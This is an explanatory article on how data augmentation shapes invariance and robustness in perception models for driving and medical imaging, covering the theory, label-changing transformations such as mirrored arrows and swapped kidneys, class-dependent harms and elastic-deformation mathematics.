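# Data augmentation for invariance and robustness in safety-relevant AI perception

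## What augmentation teaches a perception model

Data augmentation means training a machine-learning model on randomly transformed copies of labelled examples, with each label kept or changed to match. A photograph of a pedestrian still shows a pedestrian after it is slightly darkened or mirrored, so a developer gets another training example without paying anyone to label it. Augmentation is routine in image recognition. It matters most where labels are few and errors have serious consequences, as is usually the case for perception components, which turn sensor data into classes, boxes or outlines that later parts of the system act on.

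In radiotherapy, a perception component outlines the tumour in a scan, and planning software shapes the radiation beam to that outline. If the outline is too small, part of the tumour goes untreated, and if it is too large, the beam hits healthy tissue. In a car, a detector draws boxes around the pedestrians in a camera image. The braking software responds to those boxes, so it may not brake for a pedestrian the detector misses. A clinician or a second sensor may catch such mistakes, but any they miss can lead to an injury.

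Work on perception components often reports three scores. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area shared by the predicted and true regions, divided by the total area they cover together. The Dice score is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two regions' areas. Mean average precision (mAP), the usual score for detectors, averages precision (the share of predicted boxes that match a real object) over all levels of recall (the share of real objects found), and then over object classes. All three scores run from 0 to 1, but they are not interchangeable. For example, two regions of 100 pixels each that share 80 pixels have a Dice score of 0.80 but an IoU of 0.67. None of the scores weighs an error by its consequences, so missing a pedestrian directly ahead usually lowers a detector's mAP as much as missing one across the road.

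### Invariance, equivariance and robustness

A model is invariant to a set of transformations if none of them changes its output: $f(t(x)) = f(x)$ for every input $x$ and every transformation $t$ in the set. van der Wilk, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Invariances using the Marginal Likelihood*, call this strict invariance and separate it from a looser property, insensitivity, under which a random transformation rarely moves the output far:

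$$P\big([f(x) - f(t(x))]^2 > L\big) < \varepsilon .$$

Augmentation is used to make a model insensitive to a change, which is often better than making it strictly invariant. Strict invariance to rotation would help a digit reader recognize tilted 2s but make it unable to tell a 6 from a 9. Insensitivity to small tilts helps it read tilted digits without confusing the two.

Equivariance is the right property when the output should move with the input. Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025), in *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, write it as $f(gx) = g f(x)$. If $g$ rotates a scan $x$, the predicted tumour outline $f(x)$ rotates with it. An invariant model would be wrong here because its outline would stay put while the tumour moved. Formally, invariance is the special case of equivariance in which the transformation has no effect on the output, as with a class name, which cannot rotate. When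 the output can rotate, a model may have either property without the other.

A model is robust to a particular change, such as fog or a new scanner, if its score holds up when inputs differ from the training data in that way. A classifier can be exactly invariant to quarter-turns and still be useless in fog. It can also be robust to a change without being invariant to it. Suppose a two-class model gets 90% of upright images right and 90% of rotated ones, but errs on different images in the two cases. Its accuracy is the same, yet its answer flips on 20% of the images. The same distinction applies to models that outline objects. A network whose outlines rotate exactly with the image may still miss a tumour when the hospital replaces its scanner, and one with an average IoU of 0.8 at every angle may produce a differently shaped outline at each.

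If a transformation preserves the label and a classifier is strictly invariant to it, the classifier is as accurate on the transformed images as on the originals. This holds only for that transformation, and it doesn't mean the classifier is accurate on either set. For example, a classifier that labels every scan "healthy" is invariant to every transformation but misses every diseased scan.

### The augmented objective

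Ordinary training looks for parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss over the examples small. The loss $L$ is a number that grows as the output departs from the label. Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, set the ordinary objective beside the augmented one. With $n$ examples $X_1, \dots, X_n$, each an image together with its label, the ordinary objective is

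$$R_n(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta, X_i),$$

and the augmented objective is

$$\bar R_n(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \int L(\theta, gX_i)\, dQ(g).$$

Here $g$ is a transformation and $Q$ is the probability distribution from which the developer draws it. If $Q$ picks one of four quarter-turns with equal probability, the integral is the mean of the four losses. The transformation acts on the whole example, so for a classifier it changes the image and keeps the class, while for a model that outlines objects, a quarter-turn also rotates the outline.

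In practice, the training program uses random sampling instead of computing the integral. At each step it picks a small batch of examples, draws one random transformation for each, and adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered copies. Chen and colleagues point out that the resulting gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of $\bar R_n$, so this procedure optimises the full average without listing or storing every version of every image.

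### Why the choice of transformations is a prior

The objective does not specify $Q$. Choosing it means deciding, before training, which changes to the input leave the correct answer unchanged, and that assumption is the augmentation prior. The range of a change matters as much as its type. *Optimizing Data Augmentation through Bayesian Model Selection* (Matymov, Tran and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Rotation helps until the angle is large enough to turn a 9 into a 6, after which the training set contains wrong labels.

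"Prior" also has an older and stricter meaning. In Bayesian inference, a prior $P(w)$ states how plausible each setting of a network's weights $w$ is before any data arrive, and Bayes' rule combines it with the likelihood of the observed labels:

$$P(w \mid X, y) \propto P(w)\, P(y \mid w, X).$$

Augmentation leaves the prior $P(w)$ unchanged and alters the likelihood. (Bayesian statisticians also use "data augmentation" for an unrelated technique involving auxiliary variables.) *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect* (Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues, 2021) explains two reasons why the result is not a proper likelihood.

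Treating each altered copy as a separate observation counts one human judgement many times. An annotator labelled the original image once, so the labels of its copies are not independent evidence. Even a narrow range contains infinitely many rotations, and counting each one as an observation would leave $P(w)$ with no influence. Matymov and colleagues describe the practical result as an overconfident model.

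Standard training averages the log-probabilities over copies, which avoids the overcounting but has the second problem. Suppose a two-class model gives class A probability 0.9 on one copy of an image and 0.1 on the other. The average log-probability of A corresponds to a probability of $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1} = 0.3$, and by symmetry so does that of B, so the two add up to 0.6 rather than 1. One of the repairs that Nabarro and colleagues propose is to average the probabilities before taking the logarithm, which gives a valid distribution of 0.5 and 0.5. Matymov and colleagues build on this repair and also put a prior on the parameters of $Q$, so that training can adjust, for instance, the range of angles.

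van der Wilk and colleagues had gone further and moved the assumption into a Bayesian prior proper, one over functions. They start from an arbitrary function $g$, define $f(x)$ as the sum of $g$ over all transformed versions of $x$, and so obtain a prior that contains only invariant functions. Different invariances then become different models, which the data can rank.

In a safety-relevant system, it matters that collecting more data does not correct a wrong choice of transformations. Evidence normally outweighs a prior over weights as the data set grows, provided that the prior has not ruled out the right answer. The augmentation prior does not tend to fade in this way, because the training program applies it to every new example. In the analysis by Chen and colleagues, the augmented estimate converges, as $n$ grows, to the parameters that minimise the augmented loss, which need not minimise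 the real loss.

### Averaging over an orbit

When the choice is right, the gain is a reduction in variance. The set of all transformed versions of one input is its orbit; under four quarter-turns, an image has an orbit of four. Chen and colleagues assume that the transformations form a group (one can chain them and undo them) and that they leave the data distribution unchanged, so that a rotated image is exactly as likely to turn up as the original. Take any function $f$ of an example, such as the loss at some fixed parameters, and let $\bar f$ be its average over the orbit. Then $\bar f$ has the same mean as $f$, and the variance splits in two:

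$$\mathrm{Var}\, f(X) = \mathrm{Var}\, \bar f(X) + \mathbb{E}_X\, \mathrm{Var}_g\, f(gX).$$

The last term is the variance within orbits, and averaging removes it. A toy population of two images, each equally likely to appear at any of four rotations, shows the arithmetic.

| | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° | Mean loss | Variance within the orbit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
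| Image B | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.05 |

The eight losses have a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 0.09. Replacing each loss with its orbit's mean leaves only two values, 0.4 and 0.8, whose mean is still 0.6 and whose variance is 0.04. The 0.05 that this removes came from the orientation of the images. The remaining 0.04 comes from the difference between A and B, which rotation cannot reduce.

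The average loss over 100 independently drawn examples has a standard error of 0.03 without orbit averaging and 0.02 with it. Reaching 0.02 without averaging would take 225 examples. These figures describe the error in estimating the loss at fixed parameters and don't directly measure the accuracy of a trained network, though Chen and colleagues do extend the reduction to the error of estimated parameters. In one of their simulations, they estimated a mean vector of 100 coordinates that is the same forwards and backwards. Adding the reversed copy of the data cut the mean squared error by about half, as expected when every coordinate gains a second, independent observation.

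This result does not cover random noise, because adding noise cannot leave a data distribution exactly unchanged. Chen and colleagues treat adding noise as a different technique that smooths the model, although it is also called augmentation. The result does not cover blur either, since no second blur restores the sharp image. The clean version of the theorem therefore does not apply to much of what developers call augmentation.

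### When the transformations change the data distribution

Driving footage is upright, so suppose that only the 0° column of the toy population occurs in use. The true mean loss is then the mean of 0.1 and 0.5, which is 0.3, but the orbit averages are still 0.4 and 0.8, with a mean of 0.6. Averaging shifts the target by 0.3 without improving precision, because the upright losses and the orbit averages both have a variance of 0.04.

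Chen and colleagues bound this shift by the average Wasserstein-1 distance between the values of $f$ on original and on transformed data. The Wasserstein-1 distance is the smallest average distance by which one must move the first set of values to turn it into the second. In the example, the four rotations give distances of 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, which average 0.3, so the shift equals the bound. In general, augmentation helps when the variance it removes outweighs the bias it adds.

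Augmentation can produce unrealistic images even when every label stays correct. If a street scene from a country that drives on the right is mirrored, the pedestrians are still pedestrians, but the traffic keeps left, which no camera in that country will record. Lawrence and colleagues studied this situation, in which a transformation preserves the correct answer but changes the distribution of the data. To detect it, they proposed transforming a random half of the data set and training a small classifier to tell the altered half from the rest. Accuracy of 50% means that the data have no preferred orientation. With random quarter-turns, the highest possible accuracy is 87.5%, because some of the turns leave the image unchanged. The classifier reached 86.9% on MNIST.

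Augmenting such a lopsided data set can help or hurt, depending on the model and the task. For linear regression with fewer features than examples, Lawrence and colleagues proved that augmentation always helps. With $n$ examples, $d$ features and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the expected error is $\sigma^2 d/(n-d-1)$, and full augmentation replaces $d$ with $d_0$, the number of invariant features. For 100 examples, 50 features and 10 invariant ones, the error falls from about $1.02\sigma^2$ to $0.11\sigma^2$. With more features than examples, which is closer to the situation of a modern neural network, this guarantee no longer holds. Augmentation can then hurt if features that change under the transformation correlate strongly with features that do not. For example, in upright footage, height in the image is a good clue that a small red light is a traffic signal, and random rotation makes that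 clue useless.

Lawrence and colleagues got mixed results from training with random rotations. On ModelNet40, a collection of 12,311 three-dimensional object models in mostly standard poses, it lowered accuracy on the original test set from 78.1% to 62.0%. On MNIST, accuracy fell only slightly, from 98.8% to 97.6%. On QM7b, a set of small molecules whose orientations are also far from random, augmentation roughly halved the error in predicting one physical property. Lawrence and colleagues suspect that small pieces of a molecule point in more varied directions than the whole, so the model can still learn accurate information about the parts from rotated examples, but they have not established the cause.

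Those accuracy figures all come from test data in the usual orientation. On randomly rotated test data, the networks trained without rotation fell to 40.7% on MNIST and 16.9% on ModelNet40, while the augmented ones stayed at 97.6% and 62.4%. The 1.2 points lost on MNIST are therefore a small sacrifice if the network will encounter rotated digits in use, and a needless one otherwise. The theorem cannot determine which case applies.

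### From distorted digits to U-Net

Data augmentation is older than deep learning. Chen and colleagues trace it at least to Henry Baird, who in 1992 built a generator that took an image and produced randomly degraded versions of it. In the mid-1990s, researchers training convolutional networks on handwritten digits had too little data, so they made more by shifting, scaling and slanting the digits they had. Elastic distortions, which bend a digit smoothly as a shaky hand might, followed in 2003. Convolutional networks apply the same filters at every position in the image, which makes them approximately equivariant to shifts. They have no built-in equivariance to rotation or bending, but augmentation trained them to handle these changes without a new architecture. By the 2010s, random flips, crops and colour changes were standard in large-scale image classification.

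The strongest and best-known version of the claim came from medical imaging. In *U-Net*, Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox (2015) introduced a network for outlining cells and other structures in microscope images, where a training set might hold 30 pictures. They called augmentation "essential to teach the network the desired invariance and robustness properties" when training samples are few, and they singled out random elastic deformation as the key. Their network reached an IoU (an overlap score) of 0.92 on one cell-tracking data set, against 0.83 for the runner-up, but they reported no comparison run without augmentation. IoU also measures how well outlines match the truth on the test images, not whether an outline follows when the image is deformed, so they did not test their claim about invariance.

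## Deciding which changes the model should ignore

Ronneberger and colleagues credited augmentation with teaching U-Net "the desired invariance", but a developer still has to decide which invariances are desirable. The choice is fairly easy for cells under a microscope because they have no right way up. Streets and human bodies do have one, so a transformation that is harmless for cells can put wrong labels into a training set of road scenes or body scans.

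### From operating conditions to transformations

The developer starts with the operational design domain, the stated conditions in which the system should work, and lists how the input varies within it. A car's camera has to cope with low sun, rain, dirt on the lens and the car leaning in bends. MRI scans vary with the patient's position, the machine and its settings, and any movement during the scan.

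For each change $t$, the developer then asks how it affects the correct answer. Let $o(x)$ be the answer a careful human labeller would give for an input $x$.

- The answer stays, as with a slightly darkened pedestrian: $o(t(x)) = o(x)$.
- The answer moves with the input, as with a rotated tumour outline: $o(t(x)) = t(o(x))$.
- The answer changes. A mirrored left-turn arrow is a right-turn arrow.

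*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) draws a similar distinction for classifiers. It calls a change to an input a nuisance if the correct class stays the same, and semantic if the class changes. The definition applies to one input at a time, and developers should also decide input by input, because mirroring changes the correct class of an arrow but not of a pedestrian. Developers can still use a transformation that changes the correct answer if they know the new answer and update the label.

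The last step is to set a range that stays within both the variation expected in use and the variation possible before the correct answer changes. The first limit can often be measured. For a camera bolted to a car, the car's motion sensors can show how far it tilts. The tilt rarely reaches 30°, although *A Survey of Automated Data Augmentation Algorithms* (2022) repeats the advice that rotations of 1° to 30° help in most image classification tasks.

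Finding the point where the correct answer changes usually takes human judgement. *Revisiting Vehicle Color Recognition in Long-Tailed Surveillance Scenarios* (2026) describes a system that names the colour of cars. Its developers limited hue shifts to 5 steps either way on a 180-step colour circle, and inspected altered images to check that the colour still looked the same. A panel of people gives a firmer limit than one developer's judgement. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed altered digits to 40 people and counted an alteration as successful when at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit. A developer could run the same test with increasingly strong alterations and set the limit below the point where people's answers start to change.

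In use, a system may meet conditions in which nobody could answer correctly from the image, such as fog too dense for anyone to find the pedestrian. Training a detector on such images with the bounding box still in place teaches it to guess. For these conditions, the system needs another sensor or a lower speed instead.

The table applies these questions to a road camera that finds pedestrians, signs and traffic lights, and to an MRI model that outlines tumours and organs and labels paired organs as left or right. The verdicts are illustrative, and several would change for a different task.

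| Transformation | Road camera | MRI scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Small shift | Moves | Moves |
| Rotation by a few degrees | Moves; take the range from the car's logged tilt | Moves; take the range from how patients lie |
| Quarter-turn | Changes for arrows; does not occur in use, so leave it out | Moves; useful only if scans arrive in different orientations |
| Left–right mirroring | Moves for pedestrians; changes for arrows and lettering | Moves for tumours; changes for the names of paired organs |
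| Enlarging or shrinking | Moves | Moves; changes if the answer depends on size in millimetres |
| Elastic deformation | Moves, but signs and cars do not bend in use | Moves, within what living tissue can do |
| Brightness of the whole image | Stays until objects vanish into black or white | Stays if the answer rests on contrast within the scan |
| Brightness of one region | Stays for a shadow; changes for a signal lamp | Can change, since a bright spot may be the disease |
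| Hue | Stays for pedestrians; changes for traffic lights | Does not apply to a greyscale scan |
| Noise or blur | Stays until distant objects disappear | Stays until small lesions disappear |
| Erasing a patch | Stays if enough of the object remains | Changes if the patch covers a lesion |

Erasing transfers poorly between tasks. *Prompt Tuning Vision Language Models with Margin Regularizer for Few-Shot Learning* (2025) reports tests of random erasing and AutoAugment, a set of strong transformations, on satellite images and photographs of skin lesions. These augmentations generally did not help, because they distorted or removed the part of the image that mattered.

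### Traffic lights and hue

*AnchorReasoning* (2026), a driving data set, includes a simple rule for classifying traffic lights by colour, which shows how little the hue can shift before a light's class changes. On the 180-step scale, the rule counts hues of 0–25 and 160–180 as red, 20–50 as yellow and 50–95 as green. A yellow light at 46 therefore becomes green after a shift of 5, which was allowed for car colours. The band edges are approximate. The rule agreed with human labels on 97.81% of 11,318 lights, and most of its errors involved yellow.

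Developers often shift hue as part of a standard set of augmentations meant to prepare a model for different lighting. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) warns that, in models that control robots from camera images and written instructions, these shifts can interfere with tasks that depend on an object's colour. It proposes setting the hue shift to zero and allowing limited changes in saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness. This is also a sensible default for traffic lights, although cameras that render colours differently would require a small range of hue shifts based on measurements.

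The alternative is to change the label along with the light. *TigAug* (2025), a tool for testing traffic-light detectors, turns red lights green and green lights red, and updates the label to match. It also flips the light upside down so that the red lamp stays at the top. Without that flip, the image would show a green lamp at the top or a red lamp at the bottom, a signal that does not exist on the road.

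### Mirrored arrows and swapped organs

Developers need to decide separately for almost every kind of road marking whether to mirror it. *CeyMo* (2021), a road-marking data set, had too few left arrows, so its developers mirrored images of right arrows and relabelled them. They left out images with bus-lane, cycle-lane and "slow" markings, which lose their meaning when mirrored. For a model that predicts a steering angle, mirroring the image means reversing the sign of the angle. *Robust Behavioral Cloning for Autonomous Vehicles using End-to-End Imitation Learning* (2020) describes doing this for the central camera but not for the side cameras, because mirroring those would have swapped the left and right viewpoints and made the steering corrections wrong.

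*CURE-TSR* (2017), a study of traffic-sign recognition, found that adding mirrored signs without relabelling them cut average accuracy by more than 6.5%. Part of the drop came from signs without arrows. A no-parking sign has one diagonal bar, and a no-stopping sign has two that cross. Training on no-parking signs with bars leaning both ways led the model to learn a representation of "no parking" that resembled a cross, so it confused the two signs more often.

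The same problem occurs with paired organs in medical imaging. nnU-Net is a widely used program that configures a U-Net for each new data set. According to *Automated Design of Deep Learning Methods for Biomedical Image Segmentation* (2019), it mirrored every training patch along each axis with a probability of one half, regardless of the data set. Mirroring moves the left kidney to the other side of the image but leaves its label as "left kidney". Over the course of training, a kidney on either side of the image is therefore labeled "left" about half the time and "right" about half the time. The model could use the liver to tell which kidney is which, since the liver is normally on the patient's right, but many patches do not include it.

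*TotalSegmentator MRI* (2024), a model that outlines 80 structures, could not properly distinguish left from right until its developers removed mirroring from the data augmentation. *VIBESegmentator* (2024), which outlines organs in whole-body MRI, was also trained without random flips. *Extending nnU-Net is all you need* (2022) instead corrects the output, labeling each kidney or adrenal gland as left or right based on its position.

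Removing all mirroring can be an overcorrection. *Scaling nnU-Net for CBCT Segmentation* (2024) reports that, on dental scans, switching off only left–right mirroring "drastically improves results", while switching off mirroring along every axis worked less well. Mirroring along the other axes was apparently still useful.

### Brightness as a sign of disease

Radiologists identify tumours on some MRI scans by their brightness. They often look for brain tumours on a scan taken after an injection of gadolinium, a contrast agent that makes many tumours light up, and on a FLAIR scan, which shows the surrounding swelling as bright. *Mirror U-Net* (2023) reports that its network for outlining tumours performed well on these scans, and notes that both types carry a strong signal. Brightening a patch of healthy tissue could therefore create an apparent lesion, and darkening a real lesion could hide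 it.

Changes to the whole scan are safer but can still alter the correct label. *Transformer-based cardiac substructure segmentation from contrast and non-contrast computed tomography* (2025) lists the changes that nnU-Net used on heart scans, which include multiplying brightness by 0.75 to 1.25 and applying a gamma correction, which raises each intensity (scaled from 0 to 1) to a power between 0.7 and 1.5. Suppose healthy tissue has an intensity of 0.5 and a lesion 0.6. Multiplying both by 0.75 leaves the lesion 1.2 times as bright as its surroundings. A gamma of 0.7 lowers that ratio to 1.14, and a gamma of 1.5 raises it to 1.31. If a clinical rule called a region diseased at 1.15 times the brightness of its surroundings, the lesion would no longer meet it after a gamma of 0.7.

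### Harm to individual classes

Mirroring an arrow can obviously change its meaning, but the damage from random cropping, which cuts out part of an image and enlarges it to full size, is harder to predict. Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, measured this damage on ImageNet, a set of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, repeatedly while lowering the minimum share of the image that a crop had to keep from 100% to 8%. Average accuracy rose, but accuracy on the class "barn spider" fell from 68% to 46%, and on "academic gown" from 62% to 40%.

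Their explanation is that a crop can keep the label for one class and destroy it for another. They tested crops of different sizes on six networks that others had trained. On average, the images remained recognisable until less than 30% of the picture was left, but some classes were still recognisable at 8% and others became harder to recognise at around 50%. Using one range of crop sizes for all classes therefore gives some classes more wrong labels than others. The harm can also carry over to a new task. When the team reused their ImageNet networks to classify plants and animals, cropping in the original training cut accuracy on one species from 70% to 30%.

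The size of the effect depends on the network. Using a statistical test, Balestriero and colleagues identified 4.5% of classes as not benefiting from cropping in ResNet-50, compared with 1.0% in a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches, and 0.1% in ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights that is not specific to images, also helped some classes and hurt others.

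Earlier studies found that data augmentation can lower accuracy on individual ImageNet classes by up to 20%. In *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2023) tested how much of that loss was real. ImageNet gives each photograph one label even when several would be right, so they scored the same kind of network again with labels that accept any plausible answer. The number of classes that lost more than 4 points fell from 83 to 37, and no class lost more than 11. The strongest cropping turned out to be the best setting for barn spiders.

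Among the worst-affected classes, about 53% of the remaining confusions were between similar things, such as a frying pan and a wok, and 21% were between things that appear together, such as an academic gown and a mortarboard. Another 16% involved labels that mean practically the same thing, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". The last 10% were between unrelated things, such as a bath towel and a pillow, and these would worry a safety engineer most.

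Balestriero and colleagues tried turning off cropping for just the classes it harmed. This failed, and they concluded that training on crops of the other classes was enough to bias the whole model. Kirichenko and colleagues give a more specific reason. A tight crop of a car may show only a wheel but keep the label "car", so the model learns to label photographs of wheels "car". Leaving the wheel photographs uncropped doesn't fix the mislabelled car crops. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore looked for classes, like "car", that the model wrongly predicted more often as cropping grew stronger. For each of these, they chose the cropping strength that minimised the sum of false positives (other things called "car") and false negatives (cars called something else).

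| Cropping policy | All 1,000 classes | 50 worst-affected classes | Other 950 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong for every class (at least 8% kept) | 76.79% | 53.93% | 77.99% |
| Mild for every class (at least 60% kept) | 74.65% | 59.11% | 75.47% |
| None for the classes that suffer (Balestriero and colleagues' design) | 76.11% | 43.02% | 77.85% |
| Adjusted for the 50 classes with the most added false positives (Kirichenko and colleagues' design) | 76.68% | 56.34% | 77.75% |

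The adjusted policy recovers 2.4 of the 5.2 points that separate strong from mild cropping on the affected classes, and loses 0.1 points overall. More than half the gap remains, and finding the settings requires training models at many strengths.

Angelakis and Rass (2024), in *A data-centric approach to class-specific bias in image data augmentation*, cut the number of models needed for that search from 1,860 to 112 by using fewer strengths and fewer repeats. On Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothes, accuracy on coats began to fall from 86% when cropping removed 10% of each side, and was near zero when cropping reached 43%. Accuracy on sandals kept rising until cropping reached 36%. A vision transformer again behaved differently, so a limit found for one architecture may not hold for another.

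Later work has also changed the weight of each class in training instead of changing the crops. Jiang, Ban and Weng (2024), in *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation*, increase the weight of the classes the model currently gets wrong most often. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, this raised accuracy on the worst tenth of classes from 53.6% to 56.4%. On ImageNet, the rise from 35.9% to 36.7% was well within the variation between runs. With ordinary training on ImageNet, cropping narrowed the gap between the best and worst classes by 3 points, which complicates the case against augmentation. *IPF-RDA* (2025) instead estimates which parts of an image distinguish its class and protects them during augmentation.

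### When a model ignores too much

Most research on adversarial examples looks for alterations so slight that a person's answer stays the same while the model's flips. Jacobsen and colleagues studied the reverse, in which the correct answer changes and the model's does not. For a classifier $D$ and an altered input $x^*$,

$$o(x^*) \neq o(x) \quad \text{while} \quad D(x^*) = D(x).$$

They call the cause excessive invariance. To find such inputs, they built an image classifier that can run backwards. Its final layer holds 1,000 class scores, which determine the predicted class, and many other values that don't affect the prediction. They combined the scores from one image with the other values from a second image and ran the network in reverse. The resulting image looked like the second, but its class probabilities were exactly those of the first. A search method produced nearly the same failure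 in an ordinary network.

Jacobsen and colleagues attribute this partly to cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, which rewards a model for finding enough features to predict the training labels but not for using the rest. Excessive invariance can therefore arise without any mistake in augmentation. Shifting the hue of traffic lights adds to the problem by training the model to ignore hue, which it might otherwise have used.

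Tramèr and colleagues showed that a classifier trained to ignore too wide a range of changes can miss some that alter the correct answer. They studied digit classifiers trained to give the same answer when an attacker changes each pixel by up to a set amount, on a scale from 0 to 1. With a limit of 0.4, one of the researchers altered digits by hand, and people agreed on a new digit for 88% of them. One classifier was mathematically proven to be at least 87% accurate under any change within that limit. On 100 digits altered by a program, it matched the original labels 96% of the time but people's labels for the altered images only 63% of the time. On the hand-altered digits, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it assumed that every change within the limit left the correct answer unchanged.

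This kind of training searches for the worst permitted change, while ordinary augmentation picks changes at random, so the figures do not apply directly to augmentation. In the same study, Tramèr and colleagues also used augmentation, adding small rotations and shifts that preserve the digit. The resulting models agreed with people more often, but still less often than a model with no robustness training.

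### Why averages hide the damage

A rare class has little influence on an average. Suppose that pedestrians make up 2% of the objects in a test set, and that stronger augmentation lowers a detector's recall on pedestrians from 90% to 60% but raises its recall on everything else by one point. Overall recall still rises by about 0.4 points. Averaging over classes, as mAP does, gives pedestrians more weight but may not be enough. With ten classes, a fall of 0.10 in average precision for pedestrians and a rise of 0.02 for each of the others increases mAP by 0.008.

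A model can miss a tumour entirely and still get a near-perfect overall score. If a scan contains one tumour of 10,000 voxels (three-dimensional pixels) and another of 100, a model that outlines the large one perfectly and misses the small one has a Dice score of 0.995, even though the small tumour could change the patient's treatment.

Kirichenko and colleagues recommend training a second model with milder augmentation and comparing the two models' false negatives and false positives for each class. In a safety-relevant system, the comparison should cover every class whose errors can injure someone, including rare ones. It can reveal excessive invariance only if the test set contains inputs that differ mainly in the feature the model may have learned to ignore. TigAug produces such inputs by recolouring the traffic lights in a street scene, and a detector fails the test if it still reports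 red after a light has been changed to green.

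## Random deformation and other geometric changes

Geometric augmentation shifts, rotates, enlarges, mirrors, crops or bends an image, and any outlines or boxes in the labels have to change to match. Elastic deformation, the smooth random bending that Ronneberger and colleagues singled out in U-Net, is the hardest change to get right because every pixel moves by a different amount.

### The elastic deformation algorithm

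The program starts with an image and its label map, which holds a class number for each pixel.

1. It lays a coarse grid of nodes over the image and draws a random horizontal and a random vertical displacement for each node.
2. It interpolates between the nodes to get a displacement $u(x)$ for every pixel position $x$. Nearby pixels get nearly equal displacements, so the image bends smoothly.
3. For each pixel $x$ of the new image, it looks up the old image at $x + u(x)$. This position usually falls between pixels, so the program blends the surrounding ones.
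4. It looks up the old label map at the same positions, but takes the class of the nearest pixel instead of blending.

Simard, Steinkraus and Platt (2003), in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis*, work through the blending for one pixel. Its displacement of 1.75 pixels to the right and half a pixel down points to a location between four pixels, with grey levels of 3 and 7 in the upper row and 5 and 9 in the lower. Interpolating three quarters of the way along each row gives 6 and 8, and halfway between those values is 7, the pixel's new grey level.

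Blending the class numbers in a label map would produce wrong labels. If the liver is class 1, the kidney class 2 and the spleen class 3, a point halfway between liver and spleen would be labelled as kidney. An alternative to nearest-neighbour sampling is to make a separate map for each class, blend the values within each map, and pick the class with the highest value at each point.

The lookup goes from the new image to the old one, so the contents move opposite to the displacement. If $u$ is 5 pixels to the right, the contents move about 5 pixels to the left. Labels stored as points, such as the corners of a box, have to move with the contents. A point at $p$ moves to the position $q$ for which $q + u(q) = p$, so adding $u(p)$ to $p$ moves the label in the wrong direction.

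It is also easy to bend the image and the label map differently by accident. The elastic deformation function in Idiap Research Institute's *Source code for mednet.data.augmentations* (2023) draws new random displacements on every call. A developer who calls it once for the scan and once for the mask gets two different warps, unless they reset the random generator in between. Stacking the mask onto the scan as an extra channel gives both the same warp, but the default settings then blend the mask too. (The function has an option called "nearest", but that only controls how it fills in values beyond the edge of the image.)

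### Coarse grids and smoothed noise

U-Net's version draws displacements on a 3 by 3 grid from a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 10 pixels, then uses bicubic interpolation to calculate the displacement of each pixel. Simard and colleagues had earlier drawn a random number between −1 and 1 for every pixel in each direction, blurred the field with a Gaussian of standard deviation $\sigma$, and multiplied it by a constant $\alpha$.

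The parameter $\sigma$ controls how far apart two pixels must be to move independently. A tiny $\sigma$ scatters the pixels, and a very large one shifts the whole image as one. The parameter $\alpha$ controls the strength of the deformation, but it is not a distance in pixels, because blurring averages positive and negative numbers that largely cancel. Away from the edges of a two-dimensional image, the standard deviation of the displacement is about $0.16\,\alpha/\sigma$ pixels, and that of the local stretch is about $0.115\,\alpha/\sigma^2$.

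Simard and colleagues got their best results on 29-pixel images with $\sigma = 4$ and $\alpha = 34$, which gives displacements of about 1.4 pixels and a stretch of 24%. The defaults in the Idiap code, $\sigma = 30$ and $\alpha = 1000$, stretch the image by only 13%, even though $\alpha$ is about thirty times as large.

Settings also don't carry over between versions of the method. *Accurate and robust segmentation of neuroanatomy in T1-weighted MRI* (2019) describes a three-dimensional version that rescales the blurred field to a mean displacement of one pixel before multiplying it by the strength. With that version, a strength of 34, which Simard and colleagues chose for digit images, would move pixels by an average of 34 pixels, more than the width of those images.

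### Scale and folding

The same problem affects U-Net's setting when the image size changes. Neighbouring nodes are displaced independently, so the difference between their displacements along one axis has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10^2 + 10^2} \approx 14$ pixels. On a 512-pixel image, the nodes of a 3×3 grid are 256 pixels apart, and the typical stretch is $14/256$, or about 5.5%. On a 64-pixel image, the nodes are 32 pixels apart and the stretch is about 44%.

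At that strength the warp can fold over itself. If the displacement falls by more than 32 pixels from one node to the next, the lookup position moves backwards and part of the image appears again, mirrored. This happens for about 1.2% of neighbouring node pairs. A 3 by 3 grid has 12 such pairs, so with linear interpolation about 13% of warps contain at least one fold. Folding the 512-pixel image would require a fall of 256 pixels, or 18 standard deviations, which will never occur in practice.

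The general test uses the Jacobian determinant of the map $x \mapsto x + u(x)$, which measures how the map changes small areas. In two dimensions, it is

$$\det J = \left(1 + \frac{\partial u_1}{\partial x_1}\right)\left(1 + \frac{\partial u_2}{\partial x_2}\right) - \frac{\partial u_1}{\partial x_2}\,\frac{\partial u_2}{\partial x_1}.$$

The program can estimate the derivatives from the differences between neighbouring pixels. If the determinant is negative anywhere, the warp has mirrored that part of the image, and if it is zero, the warp has squashed an area flat. The developer can then discard the warp or shrink the displacements until the determinant is positive everywhere.

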